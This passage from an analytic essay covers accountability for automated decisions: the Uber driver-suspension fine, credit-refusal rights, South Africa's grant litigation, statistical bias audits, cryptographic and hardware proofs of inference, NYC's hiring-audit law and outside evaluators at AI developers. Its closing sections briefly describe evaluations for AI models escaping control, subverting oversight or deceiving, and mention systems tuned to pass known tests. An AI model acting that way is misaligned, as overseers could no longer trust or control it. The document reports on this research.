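Uber is appealing the fine. The company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation, according to Sterling's (2026) *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Gore-Langton's (2026) *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* reports a weaker statement, that Uber *no longer* deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters for the appeal because the fine concerns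 past practice. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That would put the fine at about 6.5 million euros per driver. But the count of 126 covers only one year of the period and leaves out all the drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, so outsiders can't yet tell how many people the practice affected.

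The case began in 2020, when the French human rights association La Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL. A driver whose account Uber had blocked that year would have waited about six years for the decision. The fine does not compensate the drivers, so PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

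### Britain and the United States

Britain has moved away from the EU's approach and now allows most fully automated decisions, provided there are safeguards. The limits are stricter when a decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, people must be able to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

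As Huq notes, these safeguards no longer apply once a human is meaningfully involved. The GDPR's Article 22 has a similar limit, but the SCHUFA ruling and the new credit directive reduce its effect in the EU. British courts don't have to follow SCHUFA, because the CJEU decided it after Britain left the EU. A British bank could therefore argue that its credit manager was meaningfully involved in a refusal, so the applicant has no right under Article 22C to contest it. Reviewers often miss errors, so the people who lose these safeguards may need them as much as anyone.

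American credit law entitles a refused applicant to reasons whether a human or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, which the law calls an adverse action, it must give the specific principal reasons, either in the notice or on request. The lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The reasons listed on the official sample form include "length of residence" and "excessive obligations in relation to income", which fit the loan rule well.

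A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies if the lender used a credit agency's report. The notice must name the agency and tell the applicant of the right to get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. The applicant in the example could order the report, find the stranger's car loan and have the agency investigate, usually within 30 days. This may well be faster than anything the GDPR offers. However, American federal law gives the applicant no general right to have a person at the bank reconsider the case.

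The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated in 2022 that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithm is too complex to understand. In 2023 it added that they can't just tick the closest reason on the sample form if the real one is different. Regulators can withdraw such guidance fairly easily, but the duty to give specific reasons would remain because it comes from the Act and Regulation B.

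Lenders still have to work out which reasons were the principal ones. With a complex model, different explanation methods may give different answers, and American applicants have no better means of checking than European ones.

### The South African grants case

A system can be easy to understand and still leave people helpless. In May 2020, South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for adults with little or no income. The grant now pays about 8 million people 370 rand a month each. The government checks applicants automatically against its databases and asks banks how much money reached their accounts that month. If the total is more than 624 rand, it refuses the grant.

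The rule is simpler than the loan rule, but it counts money regardless of why it arrived. Someone whose relatives send 700 rand towards a funeral is over the limit, and so is someone who shares an account with a sister who works. Applicants could appeal, but only online. The regulations barred them from submitting evidence that wasn't in the original application, so an applicant could know what had gone wrong and have no way to prove it.

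The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants sued, and on 23 January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa found the main parts of the system unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). Twala struck down the bank and database checks, the ban on new evidence and the rule that people could apply only online, and held that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments. The judgment relied on the constitutional rights to equality and social security rather than on data protection law.

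The government had argued that a programme of this size needs protection against fraud and that bank records show people's income more reliably than any other method. It conceded that the existing appeal process was too narrow but argued that a broader one would correct the mistakes. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. Officials did not update them regularly, so people who had left a job or finished their studies could still appear as employed or as receiving student aid. Twala accepted the need for safeguards but concluded that the government was using these to keep eligible people out and save money.

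The number of people the checks wrongly excluded is uncertain. A 2021 estimate cited by the claimants suggested that the system falsely rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. In allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley blames the new digital process for a drastic fall in successful applications. Approvals dropped from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when applications became online-only. But the government also set a low income limit of 350 rand that April, so automation can't explain the whole fall.

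The ruling also leaves a practical problem, because without the bank and database checks the agency would have to rely mainly on what applicants declare about themselves. A less drastic remedy might have let the agency use the checks as a reason to question applicants, but forbidden it to refuse anyone before considering their answers.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Treasury warned that complying could cost up to 139 billion rand a year, while the judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. The claimants argued that the databases had an error rate of 33% and that the government rejected 99% of appeals, according to *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (allAfrica, 2026). A high rejection rate could mean that most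 refusals were correct, but one would also expect it when appellants cannot submit new evidence. The court had not given judgment by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

### People and patterns the rights miss

All of these rights depend on somebody using them. South Africans who couldn't apply online never received a refusal, so they had nothing to appeal against. People also can't object when an algorithm decides not to show them a job advertisement or leaves them off a list of candidates for a recruiter to contact. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about the automated decisions it covers, but this information is often deep in a privacy notice that few people read. Derek Mobley could point to a rejection sent in the middle of the night as a sign that the decision was automated. He would have had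 less evidence if the system had waited until office hours.

A person who gets a full and truthful explanation still sees only one case. Suppose the bank refuses 200 applicants newly arrived in the country and correctly tells each that they received 1 point for their time at the address and needed 6 in total. None of them can tell from this that newcomers fail far more often than long-term residents with the same income and debts. The religious bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found in a language model would be just as hard to spot from a single refusal.

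People can partly get around this by acting together, as the French drivers and the South African organisations did. The GDPR allows associations to bring complaints on people's behalf, and members can pool the data they receive. But people who volunteer their data are rarely typical, and a group of refused applicants can't calculate an approval rate without the records of the people the bank accepted.

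The list of other people's scores that the Austrian expert wanted for CK would have been a small step in this direction, but it would also have exposed information about strangers. That is one reason the CJEU leaves decisions about such disclosures to an authority or a court. If the bank has kept its records, a regulator or an independent auditor can examine thousands of them without passing them on to applicants.

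## Auditability: what an auditor needs in order to check a system

An auditor can check a bank's refusal of 1,000 applicants a year later only if the bank prepared for an audit. A decision system is auditable if an outsider can use its records, the access it allows and a stated standard to establish what it did and whether it met that standard. *A Model for Evaluating Algorithmic Systems Accountability* (Kanellopoulos, 2018) similarly defines auditability as letting third parties "probe, understand, and review" an algorithm's behaviour. This requires detailed documentation, software interfaces that allow testing, and terms of use that permit it.

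An auditor of the loan rule needs the same records that let the credit manager trace a refusal, such as the inputs, the score and the version of the rule, plus the name of anyone who overruled the result. The records also have to be complete. If the bank logs only the applications that reach its software, the auditor will never learn about people a clerk turned away at the counter. Numbering every application on arrival would at least make gaps visible.

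Records and access are of little use to an auditor without a standard for judging the system's results. Kanellopoulos examined an algorithm that a large financial institution used to sort its online customers by digital literacy, so that it could offer simpler functions to the less literate ones. The institution had full control over its data but no benchmark, such as a set of customers whose digital literacy it already knew, so nobody could tell whether the algorithm sorted people correctly.

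*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) calls for criteria that let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence. "Applicants with the same inputs on the same day must get the same score" is such a criterion, but "the bank must lend fairly" is not. The auditor can test the system directly or review the bank's own tests. Lam and colleagues, who work for an auditing firm, prefer the review because auditors may not judge their own tests impartially, but they concede that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. Rubber-stamping seems the bigger danger, since a bank that does its own testing also chooses what to test.

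Auditability is different from transparency. If a bank published its loan rule on its website but deleted every application after 30 days, nobody could check afterwards whether it had followed the rule. A secret process can also be auditable. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system for court-approved surveillance, where publishing the orders would warn the suspects. Judges, police and companies would instead publish a sealed digital record of each action, prove that the records are consistent with one another, and reveal only totals.

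Full disclosure isn't always enough for an audit. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) discusses the lottery through which the US State Department gives 50,000 visas a year to people from underrepresented countries. The software apparently takes random numbers from the computer's operating system, so running it again produces different winners. An auditor with the code and the full list of entrants couldn't confirm that the announced winners were the ones the computer drew.

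### Two statistical tests

Suppose that five of the ten equally qualified applicants in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage case are white and five are black, and that all five approvals go to the white applicants. There are 252 ways to choose five people from ten:

10! / (5! × 5!) = 252

If neither race nor anything connected with it played a part, each of these would be equally likely, so the chance of this split is 1 in 252. (The earlier figure of 1 in 126 also counts the opposite split, with only black applicants approved.)

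This is a good reason to investigate, but a regulator that ran the same test on 252 fair banks would expect about one of them to produce this split. So 1 in 252 is not the probability that the bank is innocent. The calculation also depends on the panel's judgment that the ten applicants were equally qualified, which would be wrong if its members overlooked a difference in the applicants' debts.

An auditor with access to the bank's records can compare approval rates for larger groups. Suppose the bank approved 60 of 100 long-term residents and 42 of 100 newcomers. The newcomers' rate divided by the long-term residents' rate is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Under a hiring guideline that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact, and 0.70 is below that threshold. The guideline is a rule of thumb for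 employers, so an auditor would have to justify applying it to loans.

The ratio ignores the size of the groups. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor divides it by the typical size of a chance gap, using the overall approval rate of 51%:

z = (0.60 − 0.42) / √(0.51 × 0.49 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.5

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 1% of the time. The auditor needs this figure as well as the ratio of approval rates. If the bank had approved 6 of 10 residents and 4 of 10 newcomers, the ratio would be slightly worse, at 0.67, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about two-thirds of the time. With 10,000 people in each group, approval rates of 60% and 57% would easily pass the four-fifths guideline, although chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

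Neither test identifies the cause. The approvals could break down like this:

| | Long-term residents | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Low debts | 45 of 50 approved | 18 of 20 approved |
| High debts | 15 of 50 approved | 24 of 80 approved |
| Total | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

In both groups, the bank approved 90% of applicants with low debts and 30% of those with high debts, so the gap comes from the newcomers' higher recorded debts. That doesn't clear the bank, because those records might be wrong. Perhaps the credit agency, which matches people by name and date of birth, confuses newcomers with other people more often.

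A proxy can also affect decisions when the approval rates are equal. If the newcomers who apply to the bank have higher incomes, this can offset the points they lose for having lived only a short time at their address. The two groups may then be approved at the same rate, even though each newcomer had to earn more to get the same result.

An auditor can look for proxies by submitting made-up applicants who differ in one input. Changing the years at the address from 1 to 5 raises the score by 4 points, but the auditor needs data about real applicants to find out whom this disadvantages. Kroll and colleagues mention an experiment on online advertising in which changing a user's gender changed which advertisements appeared, including those for high-paying jobs. The experimenters couldn't tell how gender led to the difference.

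### How much access is enough?

For the tests above, the auditor only needs to submit applications or see past decisions. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors often need more access than this, and they distinguish four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can see or do | Example for a bank's credit model |
|---|---|---|
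| Black-box | Submit inputs and read outputs | Test made-up applicants |
| Grey-box | See some internal information | See how probable the model considered each answer |
| White-box | Examine and retrain the whole model | Search a neural network for a representation of religion |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, documents and internal test results | Find out which old loans the developers used |

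The main argument against relying on queries is that a limited number of them can reveal failures but can't rule them out. A language model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks to try. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system to pass them, as Volkswagen did when it programmed its engine software to defeat emissions tests.

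Access to a model's internals can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. If no classifier can distinguish conservative users from liberal ones using the model's internal activity, that is stronger evidence against such flattery than a set of harmless answers. An auditor could run the same check for religion on a language model that assesses loan applications. These methods are imperfect, and a better classifier might detect information that the first one missed.

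Seeing the inside of a simple model adds very little. An auditor who can see scores needs only four made-up applicants to work out the three weights of the loan rule, plus a few more to find the five-year cap. But no number of queries would reveal why the bank chose to count years at an address, or how the credit agency matched its records. Internal access therefore becomes more useful as models become more complex, while access to documents and data is useful for nearly every system.

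Companies object that wider access could expose trade secrets, and that a leaked model could be misused. While lobbying on the EU AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more moderate case for queries, which work on any kind of model, show how the system behaves, and carry fewer risks than stronger access. But the paper treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so it doesn't really contradict Casper and colleagues.

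A company can reduce the risk of leaks by letting auditors run their tests through a remote interface that never releases the model. It can also have them work in a secure room on its premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities, or bind them to confidentiality by contract, as in financial auditing. The remote interface is hard to design because some seemingly harmless outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the model. Still, Casper and colleagues point out that AI developers regularly hire researchers from their competitors, so employees may well be a greater risk than auditors. For a bank, the main worry is probably that applicants will learn how to game the rule, and a confidential audit wouldn't give them that information.

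### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

An auditor with full access still has to trust that the rule the bank hands over is the one it used. Kroll and colleagues propose to replace this trust with mathematical proof. Their aim is what they call procedural regularity, which has four parts:

- The same rule produced every decision.
- The decision-maker fixed the rule before knowing whom it would affect.
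- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random numbers involved.

The first tool is the cryptographic commitment. The bank combines the file containing its rule with a long random number, called the opening key. It runs both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the bank can't later produce a different rule that gives the same one. The random number prevents guessing. A debt ratio below 1 with two decimals has only 100 possible values, so if the bank hashed the rule alone, anyone could try all 100 and see which one matched.

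The second tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Roughly, a program turns the bank's calculation into equations and combines them into a polynomial that equals zero everywhere if every step is right. If a step is wrong, the polynomial is not zero everywhere, and one of degree 1,000 can equal zero at no more than 1,000 points. Checking one point chosen at random from 10³⁰ therefore misses the error with a probability of at most 1 in 10²⁷. The program also mixes in random values so that the answers don't reveal the rule.

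For the loan rule, the procedure would go like this:

1. Before accepting applications, the bank publishes commitment A to its rule, including the threshold of 6 points.
2. When the applicant applies, the bank publishes commitment B to the inputs: 40,000 euros, a debt ratio of 0.45 and 1 year at the address.
3. After deciding, it publishes commitment C to the refusal.
4. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule in A to the inputs in B gives the decision in C.
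5. Anyone can check the proof, and can see that A is the same string for every applicant.

If the applicant sues, a court can order the bank to reveal the rule and the inputs, and can check them against the commitments. If the bank claims to have lost the key, Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could assume the missing file would have hurt the bank's case.

Publishing A early helps guard against a subtler abuse. A corrupt tax authority that wanted to investigate certain people could guess what their tax returns would contain, write a rule to fit them, and then apply it consistently to everybody. Committing to the rule long before the returns arrive makes this harder, although a rule that adds weight to a particular postcode, sex and month of birth could still single somebody out.

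The proof does not establish that the inputs are accurate. The debt ratio of 0.45 was wrong, but the bank could still prove that it had applied its rule correctly to that figure. With the key to B, the applicant could see which figures the bank had used and spot the error. There is also no proof for people whose applications the bank never recorded.

Kroll and colleagues propose making the visa lottery checkable by deriving all its random numbers from one starting value, called a seed. The seed could combine a number that the entrant chooses, a secret number that the State Department committed to earlier, and an identifier that neither can change. The department could then rerun the draw and get the same result, and neither side could manipulate the outcome. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a bank that uses one would also have to record the seeds to make the model's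 answers repeatable.

### What proofs cost for large models

The loan rule needs only a few multiplications and a comparison, so the proof would take little computation. Proofs for large language models are much harder to produce because the models perform billions of multiplications for every token (a word or part of a word). *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured about 104 seconds to prove how the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, processed 16 tokens on ordinary processors. A larger version took 526 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, using a specialised system called zkLLM.

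Newer systems are far faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove how a model with 32 billion parameters handled 4,096 tokens. This is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but it costs 6.4 cents. A bank that assessed 1,000 loan files of this length a day would pay about 64 dollars a day and need slightly more than one processor. Cost is therefore no longer a convincing objection to such proofs for decisions as important as loans.

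Secrecy is a bigger difficulty, because Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so they suit models whose weights are already public. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which hides the weights. Solberg reports that it can handle a model with 400 billion parameters at about 111 tokens a second. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it is now open source and takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model. By default, each proof checks only one token of the answer. That could be enough if the answer is "approve" or "refuse", but the tests used texts of 1,024 tokens, which is short for a loan file.

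Both systems also prove a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Language models normally use rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests are processed at once. Solberg's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. If a bank made a decision with the original and proved the whole-number version, it might prove a different decision from the one it made. The bank would have to use the whole-number version for both the decision and the proof, and test whether that version is accurate enough.

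Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, avoids this by checking the model as it normally runs, but proves only a random sample of the computation. If a fraction f of the work is wrong, the chance that k random samples all miss it is

(1 − f)^k

If half the work is wrong, a check of 20 samples misses the problem about once in a million times, but if only 1% is wrong, it misses the problem 82% of the time. Sampling is therefore good at detecting that a provider has secretly switched to a cheaper model, but poor at detecting a small change. Song's default guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation in some category, or half of the answer's tokens, breaks the rules. That is too weak for a loan decision, where changing one token could reverse the outcome.

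### Attested hardware

Another option is to have a computer chip certify which software it runs. Some processors can set aside a protected area of encrypted memory, where not even the computer's owner can read or alter what happens. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which software it loaded there. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies this to public agencies that use a language model to help assess research proposals. The agency wants to keep its scoring criteria secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model, but unsuccessful applicants want to know that the agency followed its declared procedure.

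In Bicakci's design, the agency first publishes hashes of the approved model, criteria and instructions. Each proposal then goes through these steps:

1. The agency hashes the original file, removes hidden text and other suspicious content, logs what it removed and hashes the cleaned version.
2. The chip loads the model, criteria and instructions into the protected area, hashes them and signs the result. An outside verifier compares this with the published hashes.
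3. The model scores the proposal inside the protected area.
4. Before the scores leave the area, software inside signs them together with all the hashes and the time.
5. The agency stores this signed bundle in a log that reveals any later change or deletion.

An appeals board can use the bundle to check that the agency assessed the file the applicant submitted, used the approved model and criteria, and didn't alter the scores afterwards. A human panel decides who gets the money and records its decision separately, so the bundle can't show whether the panel took the scores seriously.

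Bicakci wrote in April 2026 that zero-knowledge proofs required too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters. FlashProve has since shown that this is no longer true, at least for short texts. Attested hardware still has the advantage that the model can run in its usual form, without a proof of each multiplication. Running in the protected area slows the model down, but Bicakci does not report by how much.

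Everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is a weakness because someone who obtained its signing keys could forge attestations. Bicakci thinks a hostile state might manage this. Information can also leak through side channels, such as the timing of a calculation, and Bicakci notes that researchers are still studying such attacks. Song adds that the method works only on certain chips. Even with better chips, an agency that maintains the list of approved models itself can approve whatever it likes, so Bicakci recommends giving the list to an independent body.

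### Consistent rules can still be bad

Neither proofs nor attestation can show that a rule is good. A bank could prove that it applied the loan rule identically to everyone, and the address term would still disadvantage newcomers. Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity doesn't make a policy good, and Bicakci warns that a badly trained model will produce "attestable but poor evaluations".

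Cryptography can prove some properties beyond consistency. For example, Kroll and colleagues suggest proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's sex were different. But the loan rule would pass this test, and the same test for nationality, because it uses neither as an input. To deal with the address term, the bank would have to prove something about approval rates, such as that the rate for newcomers is at least four-fifths of the rate for long-term residents. A program can check that condition without revealing anybody's file, but people have to decide whether four-fifths is enough.

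## Audits as they are carried out

New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers publish selection rates by race and sex for the algorithms they use in hiring, but it sets no limit on the gap between groups. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is probably the clearest test so far of government-required audits of decision systems. The results have been poor, largely because employers can judge for themselves whether the law applies to them.

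### Local Law 144

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. According to *Pramana* (2026), a paper on verifying the claims of AI agents, the employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool ten business days before using it.

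Most of the audit is simple arithmetic. If the tool accepts or rejects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths guideline. If it gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The groups are the sexes, racial and ethnic categories, and combinations such as Hispanic women. The published summary lists the rates and ratios, the number of applicants in each group and the source of the data.

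Auditors don't have to check for bias by age or disability, so an audit could miss two of the three kinds of discrimination that Derek Mobley alleges against Workday. They also don't have to check whether a high score predicts good work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, discuss further problems with the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered. They work for a firm that sells software for these audits.

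Employers may also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, as long as they contributed their own. In this invented example, two employers use the same tool:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 540 of 1,100 | 520 of 1,100 | 0.96 |

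The small employer can publish a ratio of 0.96, although the tool selects women there at half the rate of men.

Few employers have published audit reports or the required notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen audits in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13.

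These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The city's rules define this narrowly. The tool's output must be the only thing the employer considers, count for more than any other criterion, or overrule a conclusion someone reached on other grounds. An employer whose recruiters see a score next to each CV can decide, without telling anyone, that the score is one consideration among several. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* calls this "unfettered discretion". An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has a tool that falls outside it, or has no tool at all.

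The discretion may also skew the published results in employers' favor. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues examined reported ratios above 0.8. This may be because the tools are fair, but it may also be because an employer that gets a bad result has a strong incentive to conclude that the law never covered its tool.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's complaint handling and inaccurate compliance checks. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential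 violations, where the city had found one. The department struggled most with employers that had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. An agency that can't find these employers will mostly check the ones that tried to comply.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to do better. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The study may produce better data, but it doesn't change which employers have to comply.

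### Platforms and high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids the problem of employers' discretion because the European Commission decides which companies must be audited. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must have an independent audit every year. The audit covers nearly all the company's duties under the Act, such as handling complaints about removed posts and assessing the risks of its recommendation algorithm. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is negative or positive with comments, the company has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

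The first reports came out in late 2024, and auditors found failures at several platforms. One criticism is that some auditors gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was already investigating, often the ones the public most wanted to know about. Another is that duties such as assessing "systemic risks" are vague, so auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own benchmarks. A negative opinion can also be hard to interpret, because a single breach makes the overall opinion negative, and a reader has to go through several hundred pages to find out whether the breach was serious.

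For decision systems such as credit scoring, the more relevant law is the AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace how the system worked and notice when it becomes risky. It specifies what these logs must contain at a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. It would not specify that the loan rule's log must include the debt ratio of 0.45. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so an auditor who comes once a year might find half of the year's logs gone, unless another law requires the bank to keep them longer.

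Article 43 of the EU AI Act covers the conformity assessment, which a provider must complete before it puts a high-risk system on the market. For most uses in Annex III, including credit and hiring, providers check their own quality management, documentation and design process against the Act and sign a declaration that the system complies. Outside assessors are required mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. National authorities can inspect the paperwork later.

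Lam and colleagues mention an argument that these assessments should count as audits, although the Act doesn't use the word. They define a company's examination of itself as an internal audit, and there is a growing consensus that conflicts of interest make internal audits a poor way to reassure outsiders. They also point out that the Act, unlike Local Law 144 and the Digital Services Act, gives no guidelines on auditors' independence.

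A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial, even if the system makes them by itself while in use. If the first assessment describes the nightly refitting of the loan rule, the weight on years at an address could later double without triggering a new assessment.

### Outside evaluators at AI developers

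Some of the companies that train the most capable AI models have begun to let outsiders evaluate them. The evaluators look mainly for catastrophic risks, such as models escaping human control, so a bank that uses one of these models will learn little from the evaluations about bias in lending. But the evaluators' experience shows how much difference wide access makes to an audit.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was getting "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators moved into the company's offices and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. However, Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes,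 2026).

Five days after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had written under older and stricter terms. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it, though it redacted nothing. Anthropic argued in the report that misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

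METR had far more data for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed supporting evidence. Readers therefore had to take more of METR's judgment on trust, even though METR had a better basis for it.

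OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks are narrow. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

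OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the programme falls short of this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could deter employees who have something to report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that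 OpenAI acted voluntarily, but thinks it has not met Altman's pledge.

Both companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its programme as fulfilling this promise, and Mowshowitz finds it plausible that it does. If it does, the companies promised less in the accord than Altman pledged.

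### What financial auditing adds

Companies normally choose and pay their own auditors, who may fear losing the contract if they are too critical. In an experiment on environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared factories that hired their own auditors with factories whose auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the legal limit. The factories they audited also went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the way the auditors were paid.

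Companies still pay their own financial auditors, but under rules, many of which followed a scandal. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after its accounts had hidden large debts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors of listed American companies from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. Investors who lose money can also sue a careless auditor, which gives the auditor a financial reason to refuse to sign misleading accounts.

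Lam and colleagues list similar safeguards for algorithm audits, including limits on selling other services, liability for false assurances, and auditors chosen by the government. Some already exist. The Digital Services Act, for example, bars an auditor that has sold the platform related services in the previous year and bans fees that depend on the audit's result. Experience in finance suggests expecting only modest results from such safeguards, though. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard collapsed because 1.9 billion euros in its accounts probably didn't exist, and a major accounting firm had approved those accounts for years.

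METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and they could withdraw both. METR is unusually frank about the effects in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Because it needed good relations with the companies, it contested relatively few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR still stands by its conclusions.

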